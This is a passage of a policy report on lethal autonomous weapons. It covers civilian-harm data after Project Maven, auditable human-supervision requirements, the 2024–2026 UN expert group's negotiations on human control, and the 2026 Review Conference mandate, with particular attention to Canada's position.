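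Autonomy also has a clear military advantage against jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that self-guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Without it, an army would need several times as many drones for the same effect. The estimate measures how often drones hit the targets their pilots chose, so it is good evidence for automating the final approach but provides little evidence about automating the choice of target.

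There is less evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
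|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because shortly before it arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish. The figures are evidence against confident claims that AI had made the strikes safer for civilians.

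The American military itself may not know which of its strikes used AI. When Airwars asked about a death in a wave of American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Unless a government can identify its AI-assisted strikes, it cannot show that they are more accurate than the others.

### What Canada's standard would have to specify

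Canada could call the supervision in almost any of these cases appropriate or inappropriate without contradicting its policy. To detect supervision that is only nominal, Canada would need requirements that an auditor could check afterwards.

The first step is to define the standard's scope. Canada's 2017 promise covers capabilities that can exert lethal force, and a program that only suggests targets arguably exerts none. Unless the standard explicitly includes such programs, it could exclude both the Gaza and Minab cases.

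To give reviewers enough time to check each target, Canada could limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour and record how long the reviewer had the evidence open. The limit should also apply to people who supervise several weapons at once. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft in a list of targets sent rapidly by an accompanying drone.

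Extra review time helps little if the reviewer sees only an old label. The standard should therefore set a maximum age for intelligence and require at least one piece of evidence that the targeting software did not produce. An unresolved warning should block approval until a named senior officer overrides it in writing. At Minab, such a standard would have required someone either to look at a recent picture of the school or to sign a statement that doing so was unnecessary.

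The best way to test a reviewer's understanding is to plant mistakes. Suppose an exercise contains 100 suggested targets, ten of which the examiners know to be civilian. A reviewer who approves everything would be right 90% of the time but catch none of the ten. A reviewer who normally catches half of such mistakes would have about a one in 1,000 chance (0.5¹⁰) of missing all ten. The examiners should also include correct suggestions that look doubtful, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

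Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would not prevent automation bias, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants answered first and still deferred to the machine. But it would let an auditor see how often reviewers changed their minds, and whether they did so because of new evidence or only because the machine disagreed.

Authority to refuse is harder to measure. A low refusal rate may mean that the software is good or that officers are afraid to slow things down. Auditors would have to look at what happened after refusals, such as whether a superior approved the same target without new evidence. A reject button also isn't enough if every other choice is bad. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overseeing a drone had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all, and in the last round every action led to a crash.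 Commanders can avoid putting operators in that position by making waiting safe and permitted whenever possible.

To describe the ability to stop an attack, Canada would need to state the last moment someone can call it off and what the weapon does if it loses its communications link. The weapon might continue to the chosen target, break off, or look for another target. Looking for another target should count as selecting a new one without a person, even if a pilot approved the first.

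Some weapons cannot meet all five conditions. A ship's missile-defence gun leaves no time for review, so the standard would have to specify which limits on targets, area and duration can replace a missing condition. Otherwise a commander could cite urgency for a week-long search as easily as for missile defence.

Most of the resulting records would have to stay secret, but Canada could publish the pass mark for the planted-error tests and the share of reviewers who reached it. Those figures would not identify a target or reveal what Canada's software can recognise.

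## 2024 to September 2026: what the experts agreed on human control and on sharing information

The GGE spent 2024 to 2026 trying to put in writing what people must do when they use an autonomous weapon. It adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains an agreed description of LAWS, which the eleven guiding principles lacked, and a list of measures for keeping people in control. It isn't a treaty, and several governments accepted it only after weakening it in the last week.

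### Two years of redrafting

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group in all three years. During the second session of 2024, he proposed a single draft for delegations to amend. Diplomats call it the rolling text because he kept issuing new versions. By his account, the draft combined proposals that states had made earlier in 2024, and working on it moved the talks away from "political positioning" towards legal and technical detail. His account appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

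The early versions grouped the text in boxes, one for each subject. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes how the chair rewrote the first box during the September 2025 session, and how delegates turned the next day to new wording from the ICRC. The December 2025 version opened by stating that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording. This came with a reservation, which proved important, that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

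The chair revised the text in June 2026, put it into a draft final report in July and circulated further suggestions on 11 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the last session's opening meeting. Delegates then had the conference room for 30 hours. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair issued a revised draft. The next day the chair suspended the formal meeting and "stopped the clock", which lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on its last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks actually ended in the early hours of 5 September.

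Delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal evening meetings, so the public recordings leave out much of the bargaining. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

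| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | A "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage a target" | A combination "operating together" that "is capable of" doing so |
| Prohibitions | Using weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit; also making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Rules on use only |
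| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law | "Control and human judgement", to comply with international law applicable in armed conflict |
| Life-cycle duties | States should review and test weapons, train people and reduce bias | States must review weapons in line with their own obligations, and people must be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects |

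The paragraph numbers shifted during the last week as the chair deleted text. The numbers below for the final report come from a statement Türkiye made a few hours before the report was adopted.

### Which weapons count

Paragraph 25 describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Delegates disagreed over almost all of this wording.

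The chair's draft of November 2024 had referred to an "integrated combination", and the drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 to a "functionally integrated" one. Writing for EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair told delegates that this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, and each would arguably be part of the weapon on the day it took part. States might then have to legally review ordinary sensors because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon.

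This is a real drafting problem, but perhaps not an urgent one, because most of the weapons in dispute, such as loitering munitions, carry their sensor, software and warhead in one body. The problem will become more urgent as armies connect more of their equipment.

The words "is capable of" have larger consequences. Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair recorded the understanding that these words apply to everything that follows them and that a weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on each and had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a munition from the category by describing it as a device for destroying radars. A munition that can kill also remains a LAWS when it hits an unattended radar, which largely answers Article 36's earlier complaint that lethality is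 an outcome rather than a property of a weapon.

Suppose a loitering munition can attack on its own, but its owner has set it to wait for an operator's approval. On the chair's reading, it still counts as a LAWS because it could attack without the operator. If only a software update could remove the approval step, the munition probably does not count until somebody installs the update.

The paragraph excludes weapons sent against a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon is still a LAWS. A Ukrainian drone that locks on to a tank the pilot has chosen is therefore not a LAWS, while a munition programmed to attack any tank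 in a valley is.

An earlier draft apparently added a condition about the moment of engagement. One delegation objected, in another United Nations transcript, that the essential question was who determined the target, because a human who did so had already made the critical judgement. That is a fair point about who chose the target, but the facts can change while the munition is in flight. An officer may identify a column of ten tanks at noon and launch a munition that reaches it at two o'clock, after an ambulance has joined the column. By the chair's explanation, the munition is not a LAWS, although it has to tell the ambulance from the tanks by itself.

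SIPRI noted that the rolling text's characterization of autonomous weapons would not cover AI systems that help people decide what to attack. The final wording still characterizes these weapons by the absence of human intervention, so the agreed measures for human control also do not apply to targeting-support programs such as Lavender and Maven if an officer approves each target.

### What states may not do

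Most of the prohibitions in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS restate IHL. States may not direct LAWS at civilians, or use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can use lawfully. These rules place no new limits on a government that already obeys the law.

The most useful prohibition is on a particular use rather than a type of weapon. It applies when people cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. An officer who knows that a munition recognises radars well, but does not know what else is transmitting in the search area, should not launch it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites this rule as paragraph 32 of the July draft and treats it as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. On 4 September, Türkiye still listed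 paragraph 32 among those containing the word "must".

These rules and the measures for controlling lawful weapons together follow the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulates the rest. Switzerland and the United States, which rarely agree on how strict either tier should be, both said on 3 September that the draft had this structure.

One paragraph of the December draft covered more than the use of LAWS. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy these when they no longer needed them. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph that day because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty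 language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. The chair suggested that future negotiators could return to the paragraph.

Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that buyers pass such weapons on to others. Before the deletion, one delegation had been willing to accept the paragraph if a later instrument spelled out the exceptions for countermeasures, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development.

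These cuts matter for Canada's idea of a ban because, on the narrow reading of its position, a ban would mainly add a rule on development. The report contains no such rule, so a laboratory could build a weapon that nobody can use lawfully, and a company could sell it abroad, without going against anything the experts agreed.

Delegates also disagreed about which law the text should mention. Panama and Bangladesh wanted "international law, in particular IHL", so that human rights law and criminal law would also count. Israel objected that this would bring in obligations from other legal regimes, and Canada supported American wording limited to armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript of a meeting early in the final week. Human Rights Watch says the text was narrowed to IHL alone. The chair's summary of the adopted report refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict",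 which is slightly wider because some human rights law still applies in war. Under either description, the text does not cover a police force's use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime, a use that had worried Heyns in 2013.

### The ICRC's two missing rules

The ICRC supported the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but objected that it lacked two rules the ICRC recommended. The first would ban LAWS that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence or proximity. The second would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the rolling text, including one from May 2025, had contained the second rule, but the chair's team removed it.

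The ICRC's argument against using autonomous weapons to target people starts with the rule that soldiers may not be attacked once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could reliably identify such soldiers. It also warns that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse these weapons, and that police forces might use them. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and a machine that reacts to a human shape cannot judge whether that condition is met.

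The ICRC illustrates the second rule with a civilian bus. An army might use the bus to carry troops in the morning, which makes it a lawful target, and return it to civilian use in the afternoon. A tank does not switch between military and civilian use in this way, so a weapon limited to tanks, warships and military radars is less likely to strike something that has become civilian since the commander last checked.

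Public accounts of the cuts and compromises don't show either rule returning to the text during the final week. The ICRC wrote its endorsement before those cuts, so it can't be taken as approval of the version the group adopted. The ICRC's objection is stronger for people than for objects. A state could achieve much of the same protection for objects by keeping flights short, because a bus is less likely to change hands in twenty minutes than in two days.

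### Why the words changed places

From 2025 the drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records Article 36's view that such terms are only shorthand and need more specific rules to give them substance, which the rolling text was beginning to supply.

In August 2026 the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Governments cared about the order because "human" describes both nouns in the old phrase but only "judgement" in the new one. Under the new wording, control could also come from something other than a person, such as a program that stops a munition from leaving a marked area.

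Israel had objected to the old phrase because readers might take it to mean continuous human control of the weapon in operation. Israel wanted people to be able to exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Britain answered that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an armed force needs, and that the critical point is for people to make the judgements the law requires. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because other words in the paragraph made clear that people exercise control.

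Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore answered that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. A sailor beside a ship's gun faces this problem during an attack, but can switch the gun off between attacks.

The ICRC's position was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. It told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The new phrase clearly covers an officer who checks an area and programs a munition to stay inside it. The measures that follow the phrase determine whether it excludes a boundary that an engineer set years earlier, without judging the specific attack.

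The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that human involvement could become merely remote or procedural. Russia argued that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself.

### The measures in turn

The December draft first required a human to assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. The assessment had to cover the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep this measure in the July draft. The measure puts a person, not a program, in charge of deciding whether an attack is lawful. But the December draft did not specify how close to the attack the assessment must be made. Bangladesh asked for an assessment based on the circumstances and expected effects of the particular attack, not just a general one.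 The draft also did not require that the person have the time, independent evidence or authority to refuse needed to make the decision more than a formality. It did require "due regard for ethical considerations", which the final report omits.

The next requirement was that those responsible for a weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The chair's August suggestions dropped the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, but the chair's overview of the revised draft on 3 September did not mention it. A limit on engagements is worth including because the other limits do not imply one. For example, a drone with eight missiles can fire all of them within ten minutes at a single crossroads.

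The August version also contained the word "can", which the ICRC read to mean that users must be able to restrict the weapon but do not have to do so every time. A munition with a timer that goes up to seven days would satisfy the requirement even if the officer set it to the full seven days.

Paragraph 36(d) concerns changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. In December 2025 the draft barred a system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The chair replaced such terms with "material", arguing that words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is hardly more precise. A munition that flies two kilometres around a storm has presumably not made a material change, while one that learns a new radar signature in flight and adds it to its target list clearly has. Widening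 the search area by a tenth falls somewhere between these cases, and a commander would want to know before launch whether it counts as material.

Another measure in the draft requires that people can deactivate the weapon in good time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because either is enough, a drone whose radio link is jammed can still comply if it has a timer that shuts it down, but nobody can stop it before the timer runs out. This is weaker control than a person being able to deactivate it.

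Governments did not agree on whether a state needs all of these measures. The ICRC considered each one a minimum requirement, with details that vary from case to case. Canada told the same meeting that the measures were not existing obligations, did not all have to be applied together, and should depend on the context. Under Canada's position, a commander could rely on a tight search area without being able to recall the weapon, while the ICRC would require both, or at least an automatic substitute for recall. This difference could decide whether a mission is acceptable, but the report's shared terms tend to obscure it.

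### What a smaller search area changes

An example with invented numbers shows how the limits work. A munition searches 100 km² for enemy radars. The area also contains 40 civilian emitters, such as weather and harbour radars. The munition scans each emitter twice, with a 0.5% chance each time of mistaking it for an enemy radar. The expected number of false engagements is 40 × 2 × 0.005, or 0.4. If the commander cuts the area to 20 km² with 8 civilian emitters, and shortens the flight so that the munition scans each emitter only once, the expected number falls to 8 × 1 × 0.005, or 0.04.

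| Search area (invented figures) | Civilian emitters | Looks at each | Expected false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 100 km² | 40 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 km² | 8 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 20 km² | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The smaller area reduces the risk by a factor of five, and the shorter flight halves it. The software is the same in every row, so a commander who cannot improve the weapon can still cut the risk tenfold by this measure.

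The sum counts each mistake as an engagement, but a munition with one warhead can attack only once, and may hit a real radar first. Ignoring real radars, the chance of at least one mistake in 80 looks is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%, if the looks are independent. They probably are not, because a weather radar that resembles a military one is likely to fool the software on both passes. The second look may therefore add less risk than the table shows. The 0.5% error rate comes from tests, and the enemy may have placed decoys among the civilian emitters since then.

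The sum also leaves out how many people each strike would harm. One strike on a radar at a busy airport could kill more civilians than ten strikes on unattended masts. The military gain is missing too. If enemy radars are spread evenly, the smaller area contains only a fifth of them, and the commander may be tempted to send five munitions to cover them all. Five munitions, each searching its own 20 km² once, bring the expected total back to 0.2. Limits on each weapon therefore have to be combined with a limit on the scale of the whole operation, which the December draft mentioned.

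The agreed measures do not specify which row is acceptable. The ICRC acknowledged that they set no maximum area or duration. A lawyer could use them to ask a commander why the search needed 100 km², but could not reject the plan for exceeding a numerical limit.

### Reviews, tests and the words that disappeared

The life-cycle duties apply before and after an attack. In the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that Article 36 already requires them. It also wanted to delete "significant" from a paragraph on reviewing modifications, because a state could avoid a review by calling an update minor.

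The final report uses a firmer verb on the first point. Türkiye counted paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among those containing "must". But it added that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and the chair had rewritten the paragraph to accommodate such differences. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it, and the stronger verb may change very little for a state in that position.

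The ICRC valued the July draft's requirement to evaluate weapons in realistic and variable conditions. The August suggestions seem to have dropped the word "realistic", since one delegation asked to restore it. Realistic tests give better evidence of how a weapon will behave around civilians, but they are expensive and can delay a purchase.

On 3 September, the chair made another small change to the draft, replacing a requirement that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects with a requirement that these can be understood. The chair made the change because understanding is difficult to guarantee. But a state could meet the new requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody had read it. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, could have understood their system's errors if their training had covered them.

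The largest loss was the July draft's requirement that the functions of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, people must know what a weapon will do, it must do that consistently, and they must be able to reconstruct afterwards what it did and find out why. The four terms were still in the draft of 3 September, with an explanation the chair had added for delegations that did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL. Human Rights Watch found none of them in the final version.

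The legal objection has some merit. Engineers use these words in different senses, and a state might reasonably refuse to accept a duty of "explainability" before anyone knows what it requires of a neural network. One delegation had proposed, as a compromise, that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have tied the terms to a purpose the group had already accepted.

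The rule on anticipating effects still implies some predictability, because an officer cannot anticipate what an erratic weapon will do. Traceability is harder to infer from the rest of the text. The text keeps the duty to hold people accountable but no longer requires the evidence for doing so. Without a record of what the sensors detected and which setting the operator chose, investigators may be unable to tell a software error from a reckless order.

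The measures Canada had promoted against data bias and automation bias fared better. Armenia welcomed the safeguards against bias in the 3 September draft, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the later cuts.

### What Türkiye recorded and what Canada accepted

Before the adoption, Türkiye delivered a statement it had planned to read afterwards. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements did not create or alter legal obligations. It took "must" in the text to refer to duties that each state already has. It did not accept that the paragraphs reflect customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

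It also read the references to control and human judgement as setting no standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of an operation. In its reading, paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act within parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. The addition of self-protection is significant because a drone that fires back at an air-defence gun is choosing a target, even if an officer authorised such responses before take-off.

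Türkiye added that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, while Austria wanted to use the same elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye's statement does not change the text, and other states can reject its interpretation, but it is good evidence of how two governments could accept the same paragraphs for opposite reasons.

Early in the final week, Canada explained human judgement more fully than it had in its written submissions. It said that people judge which actions will keep the expected effects of an attack within IHL. Those actions may be direct or indirect control, taken before or during the attack, and people therefore use judgement to decide how much control is necessary. Canada preferred the old phrase, "human judgement and control", but would accept the new one if the paragraph kept its second part, on the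 human role in deciding the degree of control. It also suggested limiting the requirement to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate.

This improves on "appropriate human involvement" because it connects involvement to the effects of a particular attack. A lawyer could ask an officer what effects they expected and why the chosen limits were enough. But the officer or their government still decides what is enough. By refusing to treat the measures as cumulative, Canada removes what might have been an external check.

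On 3 September Canada told the group that the revised draft had "found its landing zone" and that it could accept the text as presented. Canada said it could have proposed amendments, but it encouraged others to request only changes strictly necessary for consensus. Austria and Brazil had just expressed regret that the paragraph on manufacture and transfer had been removed. Canada did not mention that paragraph, although its foreign minister once had instructions to seek a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons.

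Canada had accepted the draft of 3 September, which was stronger than the text the group adopted. The final version dropped the draft's references to predictability and reliability. Canada still joined the consensus, although in 2024 it had made it a condition that a weapon's unpredictability be "sufficiently low". It had just urged others not to hold up the agreement, so it was poorly placed to do so itself.

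### How little governments agreed to share

The December 2025 draft covered information sharing in one sentence, attached to the duty to conduct legal reviews. It encouraged the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. The wording closely resembles the offer in the principles that Canada and its partners proposed in 2022, and it likewise set no format, timetable or procedure for asking questions.

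The sentence covered how states conduct reviews but not the results. The two caveats also let a state withhold almost anything, since most facts about a new weapon are either secret or commercially proprietary.

The chair's summary of the adopted report at the preparatory meeting covered topics from the characterization of LAWS to accountability, but did not mention an exchange of information. Even if the sentence on exchanging information remained unchanged through the final week, it would only encourage states to do what they could already do. To prevent a wider reading, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

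The draft was firmer about incidents. It required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Because these mechanisms are internal, a defence ministry would have to investigate a munition that struck a school but would not have to tell the families or the neighbouring government what it found. The Pentagon could meet such a requirement while keeping its findings on Minab secret. An autonomous boat that malfunctioned at a border and hurt nobody might not count as an incident.

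On 3 September the chair shortened one of the last paragraphs on responsibility to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigations, given its place in the draft and the chair's reason. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions measures on responsibility and accountability but no duty to report to other states.

Neither the December draft nor the chair's summary of the final report includes the hotlines, notices and rules for encounters that researchers had proposed since 2021. Under these provisions, a country whose neighbour has 400 loitering munitions would learn no more about a software update to them than before. However, the characterization might help it ask a better question, namely whether the munitions can engage a target without an operator's intervention, because both governments would have an agreed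 text to consult about what that means.

Delegates did share some practice outside the negotiating room. SIPRI and Canada's defence department invited them to a briefing on 3 March about how armed forces buy military AI (UNODA, 2026). Procurement is a sensible subject for sharing practice because it is when officials specify what the operator will see and control. During the final session, UNIDIR ran four morning workshops in which delegates applied IHL to realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. These exercises let officials from different countries explain how they would judge the same attack without disclosing anything about their own weapons.

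## September to December 2026: the dispute over a binding treaty and where Canada stood

The experts' report of September 2026 left the decision on whether states should negotiate a treaty to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and gave the GGE two more years. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the group is to develop an international instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

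### What changed in the mandate

The group's previous task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements" (United Nations, 2025). The new task is more demanding because an instrument needs a complete text that governments can join or endorse, whereas a set of elements can have gaps. It still falls short of what treaty supporters wanted.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two earlier proposals. A group of seven countries suggested a one-year negotiation. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, circulated a slower version.

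| Mandate | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GGE, 2024 to 2026 | Elements of an instrument of any kind | 30 days over three years |
| Seven countries' proposal | Draft protocol | 25 days, ending in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Draft protocol | 15 days a year, ending in 2028 |
| Adopted in November | An instrument, with its legal form decided after drafting | Two years, ending in 2028 |

The conference kept Schialer's end date but dropped the protocol. The GGE's new mandate still allows for one because it uses the verb "elaborate", which also appeared in the mandate of the committee that wrote the UN's 2024 convention on cybercrime. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the result, whereas the GGE could fulfil its own with voluntary guidelines.

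Each step requires consensus, so a government that opposes a treaty will also be able to object when the group agrees on its text, when the group recommends a legal form, and when the parties decide.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol as the outcome. By that test, states should have rejected this mandate, but doing so would have left the CCW with no group working on the subject.

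### Why governments wanted different mandates

Governments had set out most of their positions at a preparatory meeting for the conference in the week after the GGE finished. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others argued that a decade of discussion was enough. Austria said that more deliberation would not resolve the disputes of the GGE's last week, and that without shared legal rules each country would develop its own interpretation. Panama proposed cutting the group to five meeting days if it would only repeat itself. The ICRC's delegate said the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

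These states also wanted to restore provisions missing from the experts' report. According to a United Nations transcript, Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission, and Ireland regretted the absence of legal reviews after modifications, such as a software update that removes the operator's approval.

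The United States drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same gaps. It said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. These changes would probably produce a better text on reviews, because lawyers and engineers have to write it together. They would also postpone a treaty the United States did not want. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

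Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they might reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Under this position, a state could still misinterpret the law, but it could hardly break a specific rule on human control because it would set that rule itself.

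Britain, France and Germany took middle positions. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work towards whatever had consensus. Britain wanted a way forward with broad support. Germany wanted deeper work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not specify its form. Switzerland and Norway wanted binding law but were open to combining it with political commitments or guidelines. A short protocol could prohibit certain weapons or uses, while a separate document, which states could update more easily, gave practical advice on testing and training.

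Singapore made the most careful argument for waiting. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard", but said that a premature one would not meet that standard if the states best able to build and use LAWS stayed out. This argument depends on whether more talks could bring those states in. The United States had at least named the issues it wanted to work on. Russia had told the same meeting that its position was unchanged, and two more years of talks seem unlikely to change it.

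### The dispute over observers

Russia's complaint about observers also took up part of the preparatory meeting. According to a second United Nations transcript, Russia said that some observers had used the CCW since 2022 to make political accusations against states. It agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental groups spoke only on their own specialities and accused nobody. Russia said the confirmation would be "null and void" if they ignored this. It also stated that its agreement set no precedent, so it could make the same argument again in November.

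Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, and its objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. On the Friday, BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) reported that Russia in particular had slowed five days of talks and that time was running out. Negotiators then argued for hours over a handful of words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

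The lost meetings only partly explain the weak mandate. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, and any of the three could have blocked a protocol even in an orderly conference. But the dispute left less time to find a compromise and moved work out of formal sessions, which the public can usually follow.

Russia's objection both restricted its critics and delayed a treaty, so it is hard to tell which Russia mainly wanted. South Korea, which supported full participation by observers, regretted that the CCW's annual meetings had fallen short of their purpose in recent years. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

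### How many states wanted a treaty

Treaty supporters could cite several large counts of states, which measured different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. A smaller group of 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. This group had 46 members at the end of 2025, and 26 more states joined in March 2026 and four in the final session. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, five more than needed for a majority of the parties.

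These 76 states had backed versions of the text from before the final week's cuts. Several of them, including Brazil and Norway, said afterwards that even the weakened report was a sufficient basis for negotiations, so the cause does not seem to have lost many supporters because of the cuts.

During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, a broader category than the headline implies.

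The largest number of states to back negotiations did so in the UN General Assembly, where decisions don't need consensus. In 2025 the Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

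The resolution was a recommendation and asked for "an instrument" rather than a treaty, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. The 163 votes are therefore better evidence that states were tired of open-ended discussion than that they agreed on binding law. They do, however, show how isolated the opponents of any negotiation were.

### Where Canada stood

Canada was not one of the five states that voted against the resolution, but it had not become an advocate of a treaty either. Before the Review Conference, Martin wrote in a 2026 policy brief that Canada had avoided giving concrete support to negotiations on new binding obligations, and urged it to join the states ready to negotiate on the rolling text.

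Canada commented often on the text itself. Automated Decision Research lists it among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session, with at least five statements. But Canada was not among the 26 governments that spoke at the preparatory meeting about the experts' report and the next mandate. Not speaking in one debate is weak evidence of a policy, but it fits Martin's description. Neither Reuters nor Jurist names Canada among the leaders of either side at the conference.

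Martin's main argument was that the rolling text already contained the human control and compliance with IHL that Canada said it wanted. Canada had also contributed papers on bias and on rules based on existing law, and it had a record of making humanitarian treaties. Martin thought Canada should use that record to shape the prohibitions, because the GGE's mandate was about to expire and few other forums could act quickly.

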